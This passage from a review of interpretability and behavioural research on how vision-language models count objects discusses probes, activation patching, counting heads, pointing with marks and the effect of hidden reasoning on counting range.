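In that best case, though, giving the same message after every answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to 50.9%. The two methods were within one point of each other in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and picture set. The error probes did clearly better mainly for InternVL2-1B, beating the constant message by 5 to 8 points on the four sets of shapes, so they do pick up something useful about that model's errors. But the model wouldn't need a hidden correct count to improve, because if it was undecided between two numbers, it could switch to the other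 one after learning that its first choice was wrong.

### Repeated actions in video

A newer experiment addresses some of the problems of earlier probes, although it uses events instead of objects. For *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) made 42,000 video clips in which an event, such as a push-up or a flash, happens 1 to 20 times. Qwen3-VL-8B was within one of the right number on 63% of real clips with one to six repetitions, but on only 5% of those with 14 to 20. Its answers were concentrated on a few numbers. A linear probe on the last vector before the output layer was substantially more accurate than the models' own answers.

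Khoshnoodi and Bargal kept clips from the same source video together when they divided the data, so no probe was tested on a video it had been trained on. Because longer clips tend to contain more repetitions, they also made 10,000 artificial clips that all last four seconds. The probes still did better than the models' answers on these clips. They state that this does not show that the models use the count information.

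However, the models received only 16 frames of each artificial clip. A clip with 20 repetitions therefore had less than one frame per repetition, which is too few for anyone to count them. A probe that succeeds on such clips must be using some other pattern in the frames that correlates with the number. But too few frames can't be the only reason for the wrong answers, because when Khoshnoodi and Bargal supplied eight frames per repetition, Qwen3-VL-8B's average error still rose from 2.9 for five repetitions to 7.9 for twenty.

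### Three-legged ostriches

A probe's overall accuracy is little help in understanding a model's failures if the probe and the model both do well on the same easy pictures. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied failures directly in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, using pictures that contradict what a model has learned. One pair shows a normal ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three. When asked questions like "How many legs does this animal have?", Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal pictures but for only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 pictures it had got right, it gave the same answer after the edit.

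They then trained a probe at every layer to predict the count from the vector at the last position. For cases where the model gave the familiar number for an edited picture, they checked whether an accurate probe at some intermediate layer had given the true number a probability above 50%. This happened in 49.8% of those cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. In later layers, the familiar number became dominant.

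This is closer to what the readout-failure hypothesis describes than an average over all pictures is, and it fits the account in which a model answers from memory. In a large share of failures, though, no intermediate layer met the criterion, so even here the hypothesis covers only some of the errors. The percentages may also be too high, because a case qualified if just one of many layers met the criterion. And if the edits usually add a single leg, a probe could predict three by detecting that the bird looks wrong, even if the activations don't encode a leg count.

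Besides using probes, Zhou and colleagues copied the vector at the last position from the run on the edited picture into the run on the normal one, one layer at a time. Copying had little effect before the late layers, so a layer from which a probe can read the true count may contribute little to the answer from that position.

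## Changing activations to find what the answer depends on

Zhou and colleagues copied only the vector at the last position. Other researchers have copied image tokens, single objects and the outputs of individual attention heads to find out what a model's count depends on.

### Copying five dots into a picture of three

*Counting Circuits* used pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. The study stored Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vectors for the five-dot picture and, at one layer, copied some of them into the same positions in a run on the three-dot picture. If the model then wrote "5" instead of "3", the copied vectors were enough to change the answer.

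They did this with 100 pairs, one layer at a time, for several groups of positions. Copying the image tokens reliably changed the answer up to about layer 15 of 28, after which the effect dropped sharply. Over the same layers, copying the last token of the prompt, a marker that opens the model's turn, became increasingly effective, peaking at layer 23. Copying the words of the question did almost nothing at any layer. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern.

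Copying every image token into the first layer amounts to showing the model the other picture, so the answer has to change whether or not those tokens contain a total. The layer at which copying stops changing the answer is more informative than the result for early layers, because it indicates that the model moves the information it uses to answer from the image tokens to the last position between layers 15 and 22.

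LLaVA-1.5-7B was an exception, because its image tokens lost their influence in later layers without the last prompt token taking over. The researchers suspect that training left this part of the model underdeveloped. The placement of the dots may also have suited LLaVA less well. Each dot sat in the middle of a 28-pixel square, which is one visual token for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's tokens are 14 pixels wide, so every dot fell on the corner where four of them meet. LLaVA was right about only 24% of the dot pictures, so in many pairs it may have had no correct answer to overwrite.

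The image tokens may already contain a total, which the model moves to the last position, or they may represent each dot separately, in which case the model adds them up on the way. An experimenter could test this by copying vectors from the five-dot picture into the three-dot picture, but only for the three dots that both share. If those vectors describe only those dots, the answer should stay at three. If it changes to five, the vectors must contain information about the rest of the five-dot picture.

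### One square that changes the count

Huang and Chang ran this kind of test in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, on a 12-layer vision transformer with no language model. They trained it to classify pictures by the number of objects, from one to ten, until it made no errors. The objects were black squares that filled one patch and black rectangles that filled three. The classifier computes its answer from a single summary vector, the CLS token.

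In one experiment, the first picture contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square. Copying the rectangle's vectors into the second picture changed the answer from one to two, and copying the vectors for the empty patches into the first picture changed it from two to one. Both changes occurred only when the vectors were copied in early layers, where the network seems to handle objects as separate items.

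In the middle layers, copying the square's vector from the two-object picture to the one-object picture changed the answer to two, and the reverse copy changed it from two to one. Both pictures contain the same square in the same place, so by those layers its vector must have contained information about the other object.

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the count from single vectors. In the middle layers, where copying an object changed the answer, the probes did poorly on object patches. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on these patches, but copying them no longer changed the answer. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers, presumably because later layers were still adding information to it.

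Part of this contrast comes from the experimental design. The copying experiment above only has to move the answer between one and two, while the probe has to distinguish ten numbers, so a vector could contain enough information for the first task but too little for the second. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the CLS token, so object patches can't influence the answer there, whatever they contain. The design doesn't explain the CLS result as easily, because the probe and the classifier both use that token.

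With larger sets, the answers fell between the two pictures' counts. One picture showed a rectangle and three squares, and the other showed only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's vectors from the first picture into the second raised the answer from one to two at layers 6 to 8. Copying one square's vectors as well raised it to three at layers 6 and 7, but adding a second square's vectors never produced four. If each vector held the full total and the network simply reported it, the first copy should have produced four. An average over many patches, some from each picture, would give intermediate answers like these.

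Qwen2.5-VL shows the same mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses. The previous section's probe, which read the total from the dots' own tokens, became more accurate between layers 15 and 23, the same layers in which copying the image tokens loses its effect. The total is therefore easiest to read from the dots' tokens after the model has mostly stopped using them.

### Reading a vector with the model itself

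Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, replaced the trained probe with CountScope, a simple prompt with a placeholder, such as a single object, followed by a question about how many there are. They copy vectors from another picture into the placeholder and note which number the model gives. If the vector of the third object in a row produces "3", the model can interpret that vector as a three.

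CountScope isn't trained on labelled pictures, so it can't memorise layouts or do the adding itself. But it shows only what a vector does in the test prompt, which may differ from what the vector does in the picture it came from.

Hasani and colleagues changed activations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5 as they processed pictures of one to nine shapes, and in language models as they processed lists such as "apple, apple, apple". To find which part of the input the answer depends on, they first set the image tokens to zero, which lowered the probability of the right number by 0.95 for three objects, 0.76 for five and 0.45 for nine. Setting the question's tokens to zero never lowered it by more than 0.11. In both models the image comes before the question, and tokens can affect only later ones, so the request to count can't affect the image tokens.

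The researchers remark that VLMs are less sensitive beyond five objects, while language models stay sensitive up to about ten. In the zeroing experiment, this may reflect accuracy more than where the count is. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, zeroing can lower it by at most 0.5. If zeroing brings the probability close to zero, the drops roughly match the model's original performance. The drops show no sign of a separate break after five, and ordinary estimation noise with a Weber fraction of 0.09 would produce accuracies within six percentage points of them at every number from one to nine.

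Blank parts of the picture also contained the count. In pictures of ten by ten patches, copying background patches into CountScope gave the right number an average probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for patches with objects. In pictures of three by three patches, the object patches did slightly better, at 0.48 against 0.44. Background patches can carry the count because patches share information in the vision encoder. They may also have done better in the larger pictures because there were more of them, 95 in a picture with five objects. But this can't be the whole explanation, since in three-by-three pictures with three objects, the six blank patches did worse than the three occupied ones.

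These results suggest that the model finishes some of the adding before its language backbone processes the question. If it kept one detection per object and added them up at the end, a blank patch would contribute nothing to the total.

### Does the count continue from picture to picture?

If a model keeps a running count, successive items should carry successive numbers. This was the case in lists of identical words, where each of the first five items yielded its own position with a probability of about 1.00, and the ninth did so with a probability of 0.84. In pictures of five identical objects, ordered from top left to bottom right, the probabilities were 0.51, 0.63, 0.71, 0.34 and 0.76, and the fourth object yielded "5" more often than "4". In photographs, the average probability was 0.38, and the fourth and fifth objects most often yielded "3" and "4", each one too low.

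However, successive numbers could appear without a counter. A token in the backbone can use only the tokens before it, so a token near the bottom right can use information about more objects than one at the top left. The numbers would also rise along the row if each token separately added up everything before it.

Hasani and colleagues tested this by copying the supposed counter from one input to another. They copied the vectors for the last few items of one input over those for the first few items of another. Suppose the first input has four objects, the second has five, and the researchers copy the vectors for two. The second input still has five objects, so a model that recounts them should output "5". If the model instead continues from the copied items, it should start at four, add the three remaining objects and output "7".

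The table gives the average probabilities of the continued number and of the unchanged one, in that order.

| Input | One item copied | Two items | Three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, question first (Qwen2.5) | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.28 |
| List, question last (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.17 |
| Picture, task stated first (Qwen2.5-VL) | 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.27 |
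| Picture, question last (Qwen2.5-VL) | 0.24 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.27 |
| Picture, task stated first (InternVL3.5) | 0.25 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.08 |
| Picture, question last (InternVL3.5) | 0.36 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.16 | 0.53 / 0.11 |

In the first row, the two figures for three copied items add up to more than 1. This can happen only if the two predictions are sometimes the same, as they are when the first list has three items and the researchers copy all of them. The column for two items is therefore safer to compare.

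In that column, lists show an almost perfect effect when the question comes first and almost none when it comes last. For images, the probability is roughly a half in both cases. The effect for images is therefore partial, and for Qwen2.5-VL the continued number is only slightly more probable than the unchanged one. It is still hard to explain without some kind of running state, because no sum over five objects comes to seven.

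The researchers' summary score averages the rise in the predicted answer's probability with the fall in the original answer's probability, so an intervention that disrupts the model without making the predicted answer more likely can still get up to half the maximum score. For example, copying a single item in a list scored 0.23 even though the predicted number had a probability of zero.

Another transplant gave clearer results for pictures than for lists. This time the researchers copied the activations of the last items in one input over those of the last items in another. If the source had more items, the answer matched the source's count, and if it had fewer, the answer was the highest number left among the items they hadn't replaced. Copying the last object of a four-object picture over the last of seven should give "6", although seven objects are present. Qwen2.5-VL gave the number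 predicted by this rule an average probability of 0.64 to 0.86, depending on how many items were copied and where the question was placed. The model seems to answer with the largest running total among the items.

When Hasani and colleagues copied vectors only up to a certain layer, small numbers became readable at around layer 5 and the number nine at around layer 16, in both kinds of model. An internal counter would produce this order, but so could the crowding of large numbers.

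A model can also use commas to track its position in a list. The commas encoded position at least as clearly as the words did, and overwriting every comma's activations with those of the first comma ruined the count. Pictures have no separators, which may be one reason why the model's running totals are less regular for them.

### The heads that carry the count

*Counting Circuits* also copied the output of one attention head at a time from the five-dot run to the three-dot run and measured how far the balance between the two answers shifted. Of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 784 heads, 43 passed the threshold of 0.05. Three neighbouring heads in layer 26 had the largest effects, between 0.72 and 0.80. The twentieth head on the list scored only 0.054, so the total of 43 depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

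They then sorted heads by where they attend and by the words their outputs most resemble, using a translation method they call HeadLens.

| Type of head | Where | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Mostly layer 1 | Attention to objects; outputs resemble words for colour and shape |
| Cross-modal routing | Mainly layers 18 to 24 | Heavy attention to the image; outputs begin to resemble number words |
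| Counting aggregation | Late layers, especially 26 | Mostly attention to text; outputs resemble the right number |
| Existence and difficulty | Layers 23 and 26 | One output resembles "1" whenever there is an object; another resembles words such as "impossible" for larger sets |

The name "aggregation" probably overstates what the heads in layer 26 do. Copying the activation at the last prompt token is most effective at layer 23, so by then that position already has most of the information the answer needs. The layer 26 heads come too late to add up dots and more likely turn a quantity into a number word, which would make them part of the readout. The adding would have to happen earlier, among the image tokens or in the routing heads.

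There is also some reason to doubt that the difficulty head represents difficulty. Translating a vector into its nearest words always produces words, even if the vector doesn't represent what they mean. The head's output differs between one dot and nine, and it may lie near "unnecessary" in one case and "impossible" in the other by chance. Nobody has yet changed this head's output to see whether the model becomes more or less cautious.

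As a practical test, *Counting Circuits* also trained Qwen2.5-VL on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons, with an extra penalty that, in the layers the paper had identified, pushed attention towards the objects. It also sharpened the attention of the important heads. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 84.8% on realistic generated pictures and from 58.8% to 64.2% on a set of photographs. Ordinary training on the same pictures accounted for more than half of each gain. Sharpening the heads added 2.5 points on the generated pictures, which is only four or five of the 180 pictures. The model counted more accurately, but the gains are weak evidence for the circuit.

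Zhang (2026), in *AROMA*, looked within a single cross-attention head of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and measured how strongly each direction in its 128-dimensional space affected the model's expected number. Four directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity but less than 10% of the head's activity. Several of the studies of number codes described earlier looked for the direction in which activations vary most, an approach that could easily have missed these four directions.

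Small changes along the four directions shifted the expected number almost exactly as the local slope predicted, but large changes did not. Zhang therefore recalculated the direction after every small step. On 112 pictures that the model had miscounted, this procedure reached the target number 81% of the time, compared with 15% for a fixed direction with steps of the same size. The model then wrote the right answer for 80 of the 112. As in the steering along probe directions, Zhang had to supply the right answer as the target, so the experiment shows that the model's answer can be controlled, not that the model already knew the correct count. The results do suggest that the path from one number to another is curved, at least in this head, because a single direction should have done much better on a straight internal scale.

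### When copying the last token does nothing

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) asked VLMs the colour of a banana in a picture where it was blue, so that the picture conflicted with what the models had learned about bananas. The researchers then copied in vectors from a run on a yellow banana. Copying them only at the last position, as researchers usually do with language models, left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged. Copying them at all positions changed 60% to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Copying only at image tokens produced most of this effect, while copying only at text tokens produced almost none.

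They conclude that the standard method fails for VLMs because visual information is spread over many tokens. But they copied at only one layer in each model, near the point where the visible colour first overtakes the remembered one. In Qwen2.5-VL's dot pictures, the last prompt token also had little influence before layer 15 and a great deal at layer 23, so given the handover we would expect a null result in the middle of the network.

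Their own figures support this reading. The table lists nine models by the average depth of the overtaking point.

| Model | Depth of overtaking point | Effect of image tokens, as a share of copying everything |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 101% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 100% |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 97% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 99% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 100% |
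| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 99% |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 70% |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the two low values to differences in architecture that disappear in larger models. The depth of the overtaking point explains them at least as well. The image tokens had the full effect in every model where that point came at 60% or earlier, and less in the two models where it came later. In those two, the information was probably still moving between the image and text tokens, so neither group had all of it, and copying one group at a time would miss what depends on both.

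Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, copied the last token's activations at every layer in five VLMs and did change most answers, mainly in the second half of each network. But they kept the picture fixed and changed the question from the object's colour "here" to its colour "usually", so the difference entered through the text. Still, the experiment shows that last-token copying works in VLMs if it is done in late enough layers. They also found that a few early heads direct the flow of information and a few late ones write the answer, much like the routing heads and the supposed aggregation heads in the counting circuit.

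### Which mechanisms fit the results

None of the four mechanisms accounts for all of these results. Adding up detections fits the early layers of Huang and Chang's network, where each added object raises the answer by one. It also fits the Go boards in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, where blocking a stone lowered the answer by one. It doesn't explain why a square's vector changes the count, or why blank patches contain the count. A graded magnitude would explain the in-between answers from partial copies. The transplanted totals suggest a running counter.

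Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the networks. In Huang and Chang's transformer, and in a VLM's vision encoder, every patch can use information from every other patch, so nothing imposes an order for counting. The VLM's language backbone does impose an order, because it processes image tokens row by row and each token can use only earlier ones. A VLM could therefore form a rough total in the encoder and build running totals on top of it in the backbone, in which case CountScope would detect both.

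A conflict over timing is harder to resolve because both results come from the same model. In *Counting Circuits*, Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens have lost most of their influence by layer 22, but Hasani and colleagues shifted its answers by changing the objects' vectors at layers 21 to 26. They added the average difference between the vectors for two positions in the count, and the score was 0.47 for a shift of one, 0.62 for a shift of two and 0.25 for a shift of four. They changed six layers at once, which may have sustained a signal that would fade after a change to one layer. Their score can also rise when the change only disrupts the answer, while *Counting Circuits* required the exact number from the other picture. Running both interventions on the same set of pictures would settle the matter.

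Patch alignment can't easily explain the conflicts, because all of these experiments fitted the objects to the patch grid. Hasani and colleagues, for instance, made each object the size of a patch. This makes it easy to copy the activations for one object, but it also means the model doesn't have to assemble an object from parts.

The alignment of dots with patches limits how far the results generalise. Che and colleagues found that a small transformer learned to separate counts much more slowly when disks straddled two patches. If an experimenter moved every dot by half a patch, each dot would share its tokens with blank space and perhaps with a neighbour, and there might be no single vector for a counter to update. Hasani and colleagues' photographs come closest to such a test. The successive numbers were weaker in the photographs, and the researchers did not try the transplant on them.

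Few of these studies connect the interventions to the patterns that psychologists measure. Huang and Chang's network makes no errors, so it has no error curve to change. The patching experiments in *Counting Circuits* measure how many answers flip, and Hasani and colleagues mostly average their results over all numbers. Nobody has reported how the spread of a VLM's answers at each set size changes when a researcher damages the heads that matter for counting.

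A researcher could add the same amount of random noise to the routing heads' output for pictures of 5, 10 and 20 dots, repeat this many times, and measure the scatter of the answers for each number. The scatter should double each time the number doubles if these heads represent number on a logarithmic scale, and stay the same if the scale is evenly spaced. Adding noise to the late heads in layer 26 in the same way would show whether damage to the readout produces near misses or jumps to numbers the model often gives.

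## Counting one object at a time

The interventions described so far change what a model computes before it writes anything. People count partly outside their heads, by pointing and saying number words. A model can similarly write text or draw marks on the picture, and an experimenter can then check each step.

### Five principles and the errors they allow

In 1978 Gelman and Gallistel proposed that counting follows five principles, which Jia and colleagues use to test models. Each item gets exactly one number word (one-to-one correspondence). The words always come in the same order (stable order). The last word gives the size of the set (cardinality). A person can count things of any kind (abstraction), and counting them in any order gives the same total (order irrelevance).

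Children can usually recite number words before they know what the words mean. They learn the meanings slowly, first "one", then "two", then "three". Testolin and colleagues took the counting levels they assigned to VLMs from this research. Gelman and Gallistel believed that children grasp the principles of counting before they can apply them reliably. Wynn's experiments around 1990 suggested otherwise for cardinality, because young children who could count a row of toys often grabbed a handful when asked for a certain number.

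Even children who know the routine lose track, especially when a set is large or disorganised. Pointing at or touching each item helps them match words to items one to one. It helps less if a child hasn't yet learned to coordinate the gestures with the words. Children also count more accurately when the items form a regular pattern.

Skips and double counts should produce a different error curve from estimation. Suppose a child has a 3% chance of skipping each item and a 1% chance of counting it twice. Each item then adds 0.98 to the total on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total for N items is 0.2√N. The table compares this child with someone who estimates with a Weber fraction of 0.15.

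| | Counting 10 items | Estimating 10 | Counting 40 items | Estimating 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 9.8 | 10 | 39.2 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 6 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the number | 6% | 15% | 3% | 15% |
| Exactly right | 68% | 26% | 31% | 7% |

The child's answers become relatively more precise as the set grows, but a parallel sum that misses items at random shows the same pattern. A child who loses their place can also miss a whole row, which disrupts this pattern. A record of which items the counter included is better evidence because it shows each skip and double count.

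### Nine models with a finger

To get such a record, Jia and colleagues let nine models draw on the picture. When a model gave a set of coordinates, a simple program drew a numbered mark at each one and sent the picture back. The program then prompted the model to check whether each mark was on a different object and whether any object was still unmarked. In some conditions the model could also enlarge a region, grey out counted objects or add a grid. None of these tools could recognise an object, so the model had to do that itself.

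The 682 pictures consisted of 302 dot displays, 200 photographs with 8 to 80 objects and 180 photographs with 2 to 10. The experimenters knew the true position of every object in the dot displays and the denser photographs, so they could sort the marks into hits, duplicates (a second mark on the same object) and phantoms (marks on nothing), and list the objects a model missed.

The models also answered directly, giving only a number. The counting range, or R80, is based on these answers for the dot displays. It is the largest number of dots at which a non-increasing curve fitted to exact accuracy is still at least 80%. The pointing error in the table is the typical distance from a hit to its object, in thousandths of the picture's shorter side. The last two columns give exact accuracy on the 50 dot displays that all the models saw.

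| Model | Counting range (95% interval) | Pointing error | Direct answer | With marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 1.6 | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 10.7 | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 33.9 | 72% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 5.1 | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 8.7 | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 40.4 | 48% | 18% |
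| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 11.9 | 52% | 38% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 29.4 | 54% | 28% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 34.1 | 66% | 50% |

The range of 3 for Grok 4.20 is unreliable. Five models with longer ranges got fewer of the dot displays right. Grok 4.20 was tested on only some of the set sizes, with four pictures of each, so one or two mistakes on small sets could greatly shorten its range.

Photographs were much harder than dots. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, direct answers were right between 11% and 52% of the time. Even the two strongest models were right only about 20% of the time when there were more than 60 objects.

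Marking reliably raised accuracy in only two of 27 comparisons, which covered nine models and three kinds of picture. Flash-Lite's counting range on dots rose from 7 to 20, and Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on photographs with few objects rose from 66% to 79%. Four models did reliably worse on dots with marking. Seeing the marks added little, since listing coordinates without seeing them on the picture worked as well or better in 11 of 15 comparisons.

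Jia and colleagues conclude that a finger helps only models that can already point. On regular displays of dots 28 pixels across, Gemini 3.7 Flash's marks typically landed one pixel from the centre of a dot. GPT-5 mini's typically landed 40 pixels from the centre, outside the dot, and were about as close to the points of an even grid as to the dots. (A mark could count as a hit if it was within half the usual distance between neighbouring dots.) But precise pointing isn't sufficient, since Qwen3-VL-8B pointed about as precisely as Gemini 3.1 Pro and its accuracy on dots still dropped by 14 percentage points.

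### Skipped objects

In dense photographs, the models that could point erred mainly by skipping objects. Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects and marked about 4 twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29 and marked 2 twice. Children also skip objects more often than they double count them.

This resemblance doesn't establish that the models were losing their place. They usually placed many marks per call, so they may never have detected the missing objects, as the detect-and-sum account would predict. Jia and colleagues tried to separate looking from marking by allowing only one mark per call, so that a model saw each mark before choosing the next. On dots, Flash-Lite's phantoms fell from 22 to 6 per 100, but its omissions rose from 15 to 44, mostly because it stopped early. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 68% of the dots unmarked but still gave the right number for 85% of the pictures, so it must have accounted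 for most of those dots some other way.

The arrangement of the dots gives better evidence that marking changes the procedure. With direct answers, Flash-Lite was right on 51% of regular displays, 58% of random ones and 67% of clustered ones. With marks, it was right on 90%, 79% and 71%, the order found in children. It still did well on hexagonal lattices and lattices with gaps, where multiplying rows by columns gives the wrong total. The advantage of regular displays disappeared when the lattice was tilted, presumably because the rows were no longer easy to follow. Qwen3-VL-8B had no such advantage on hexagonal lattices or lattices with gaps, so this result rests mainly on one model.

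### Whether the answer comes from the marks

On the dense photographs, the number of marks a model drew matched its direct answer only 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. The two should match if the model estimates the number first and then draws that many marks.

Jia and colleagues also had the program secretly remove one correct mark from a model's first set, renumber the rest and return the picture to the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash marked the object again in 84% of runs, Flash-Lite in 57% and GPT-5 mini in 33%. The final answer matched the number of visible marks in 84% of runs for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 87% for Flash-Lite. The researchers conclude that "the trace is the computation" for models that can point.

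That conclusion is too strong, because once a model has replaced the missing mark, the number of marks again equals the original total, and a model relying on an estimate could give the same answer. The runs in which the model did not restore the mark are more informative. On photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B restored it only 15% of the time, yet its answer matched the number of visible marks in 98% of runs. It evidently took its answer from the record without checking the record against the picture. It may not have counted the marks, though, because the program's message after each call included the highest number drawn.

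Another test concerned order irrelevance. Four models marked the same 68 dot displays in reading order, from top left to bottom right, and in the reverse order. Because a model can give different answers to the same request, the experimenters ran each order twice.

| Model | Same total when repeating an order | Same total in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% |
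| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 13% |

Part of the effect arises because going through the dots in reverse is harder, and doing so lowered Flash-Lite's accuracy from 60% to 47%. The experimenters therefore turned the pictures upside down and asked the models to count in ordinary reading order, which reverses the sequence of dots without the awkward instruction. Flash-Lite's totals still disagreed about 10 percentage points more often than when it counted twice in the same order, but Gemini 3.7 Flash's did not. Summing the dots in parallel would give the same total in any order, so the order in which the weaker models count the dots seems to affect their totals.

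### Why written counting failed sooner

Asking Gemini 3.7 Flash to count step by step in writing shortened its counting range from 150 dots to 80. Jia and colleagues read its 30 written replies for pictures with 80 or more dots. In six, the model tallied the dots row by row, and all six totals were right. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated each one and added the estimates. Eight of these 24 totals were right, and the average across all 24 was 7.2 dots too low.

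So the model was mostly estimating region by region. If it splits 100 dots into four regions and underestimates each by about two, the total is about eight too low. Random errors would partly cancel across regions, but a consistent underestimate adds up. The researchers argue that a written routine has no record outside the text, so the model estimates when there are too many dots to tally.

Half of these pictures showed nearly regular lattices, and Gemini 3.7 Flash may have tallied rows only where they were easy to see. It was also the only model whose range was smaller with written counting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's range was 150 either way, and written counting raised Flash-Lite's from 7 to 15. The intervals for Gemini 3.7 Flash also overlap, at 60 to 120 for written counting and 100 to 200 for direct answers.

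### Hidden reasoning in direct answers

The direct answers may not have been estimates either, because a model can reason in hidden text before it answers. Jia and colleagues set reasoning effort to low where they could, but most of the models still reasoned before answering with a single number.

| Model | Median hidden tokens, all pictures | Median for 40 or more dots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B | 0 | 0 |
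| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 122 | 120 |
| GPT-5 mini | 128 | 352 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 480 | 1,720 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 482 | 1,294 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1,894 | 4,288 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 1,744 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 248 |

At 150 dots, Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 3,146 hidden tokens, which is enough to list every dot. Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered immediately but tended to reason about large sets of dots, much as people switch from estimating to counting when they have time. An accuracy curve that mixes estimating and counting can't be used to measure the noise of either.

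Experimenters keep people from counting by showing displays briefly or giving them something else to say. The nearest equivalent for a model is to switch reasoning off, allow no tools, require the number immediately and check that the provider reports no hidden tokens. The two Qwen models met this standard from the start, with ranges of 6 and 7. When the researchers switched reasoning off, Flash-Lite's range fell from 7 to 4 and GPT-5 mini's from 7 to 2. They could not switch reasoning off for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which still used about 500 tokens at the lowest setting and had a range of 120.

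This undermines earlier sections' use of the 150-dot ranges as evidence that recent models have no limit near five. If noise is proportional to number, a model needs a Weber fraction of about 0.39/n to reach 80% exact accuracy at n dots. For 150 dots that is 0.0026, less than a fiftieth of a typical adult's. The models more plausibly counted the dots in hidden text. Claude Sonnet 5 may be an exception, because it gave 90% of its direct answers without hidden reasoning and its range was 20, but the interval for that range extends down to 6.

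Ranges of 2 to 7 without reasoning don't demonstrate subitizing, even though they resemble human ranges. The same formula gives Weber fractions between about 0.06 and 0.2, so ordinary estimation noise would be enough to produce them. Switching off reasoning also reproduces only part of the effect of a brief display, which limits how much people see as well. An experimenter would still have to make the picture harder to see, and even then the model might update a counter from layer to layer.

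### Prompting and training models to point

In *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts, which they liken to human estimation and to increasingly careful counting. They asked the model for only the number, for a separate label for each object, or for a labelled box around each object. On computer-generated pictures of 8 to 40 solid shapes, the more structured prompts clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 (best accuracy 61%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%) but not GPT-5 (21%). On photographs, only Gemini improved, and only slightly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so the number-only prompt may not have measured pure estimation.

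As in the experiments of Campbell and colleagues, varied objects were easier to count. Averaged over the prompts, Gemini was right on 70% of pictures with mixed shapes and 53% of those with one shape.

Training makes a larger difference than prompting. Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, trained four open models on simple pictures of one to nine objects. One version of each model learned to answer directly, while another learned to write the coordinates of every object and then the total. They tested both versions on pictures of 10 to 18 objects. They also scored the second version a different way, using the number of coordinates it wrote as its answer instead of the total it stated.

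| Model | Direct answer | Coordinates, then stated total | Number of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 31% | 19% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32% | 46% | 95% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 30% | 72% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 46% | 97% | 98% |

The models could keep pointing well beyond nine objects, but some could not give the total. Qwen2.5-VL 3B's stated total matched its own list of coordinates only 21% of the time. In Gelman and Gallistel's terms, it kept one-to-one correspondence but violated cardinality. No training picture had a total above nine, so this may be the same kind of readout failure as in the model that stopped at 49 Go stones. Without the training, pointing lowered accuracy in all four models, and InternVL3.5's fell from 47% to 24%.

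Alghisi and colleagues also tested what the stated total depends on, using pictures of one to nine objects. Accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points when they supplied the correct coordinates and replaced the picture with a black image, but by more than 80 points when they deleted one coordinate from the list. Once the list exists, then, the model is counting items of text, so its errors at that stage are evidence of how it counts a list but provide little evidence of how it represents seen quantity.

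In another version, the models wrote an "X" for each object instead of its coordinates, and accuracy on the larger sets fell by at least 60 points, so extra writing alone was not enough. A coordinate, like a pointing finger, specifies which object the model has just counted.

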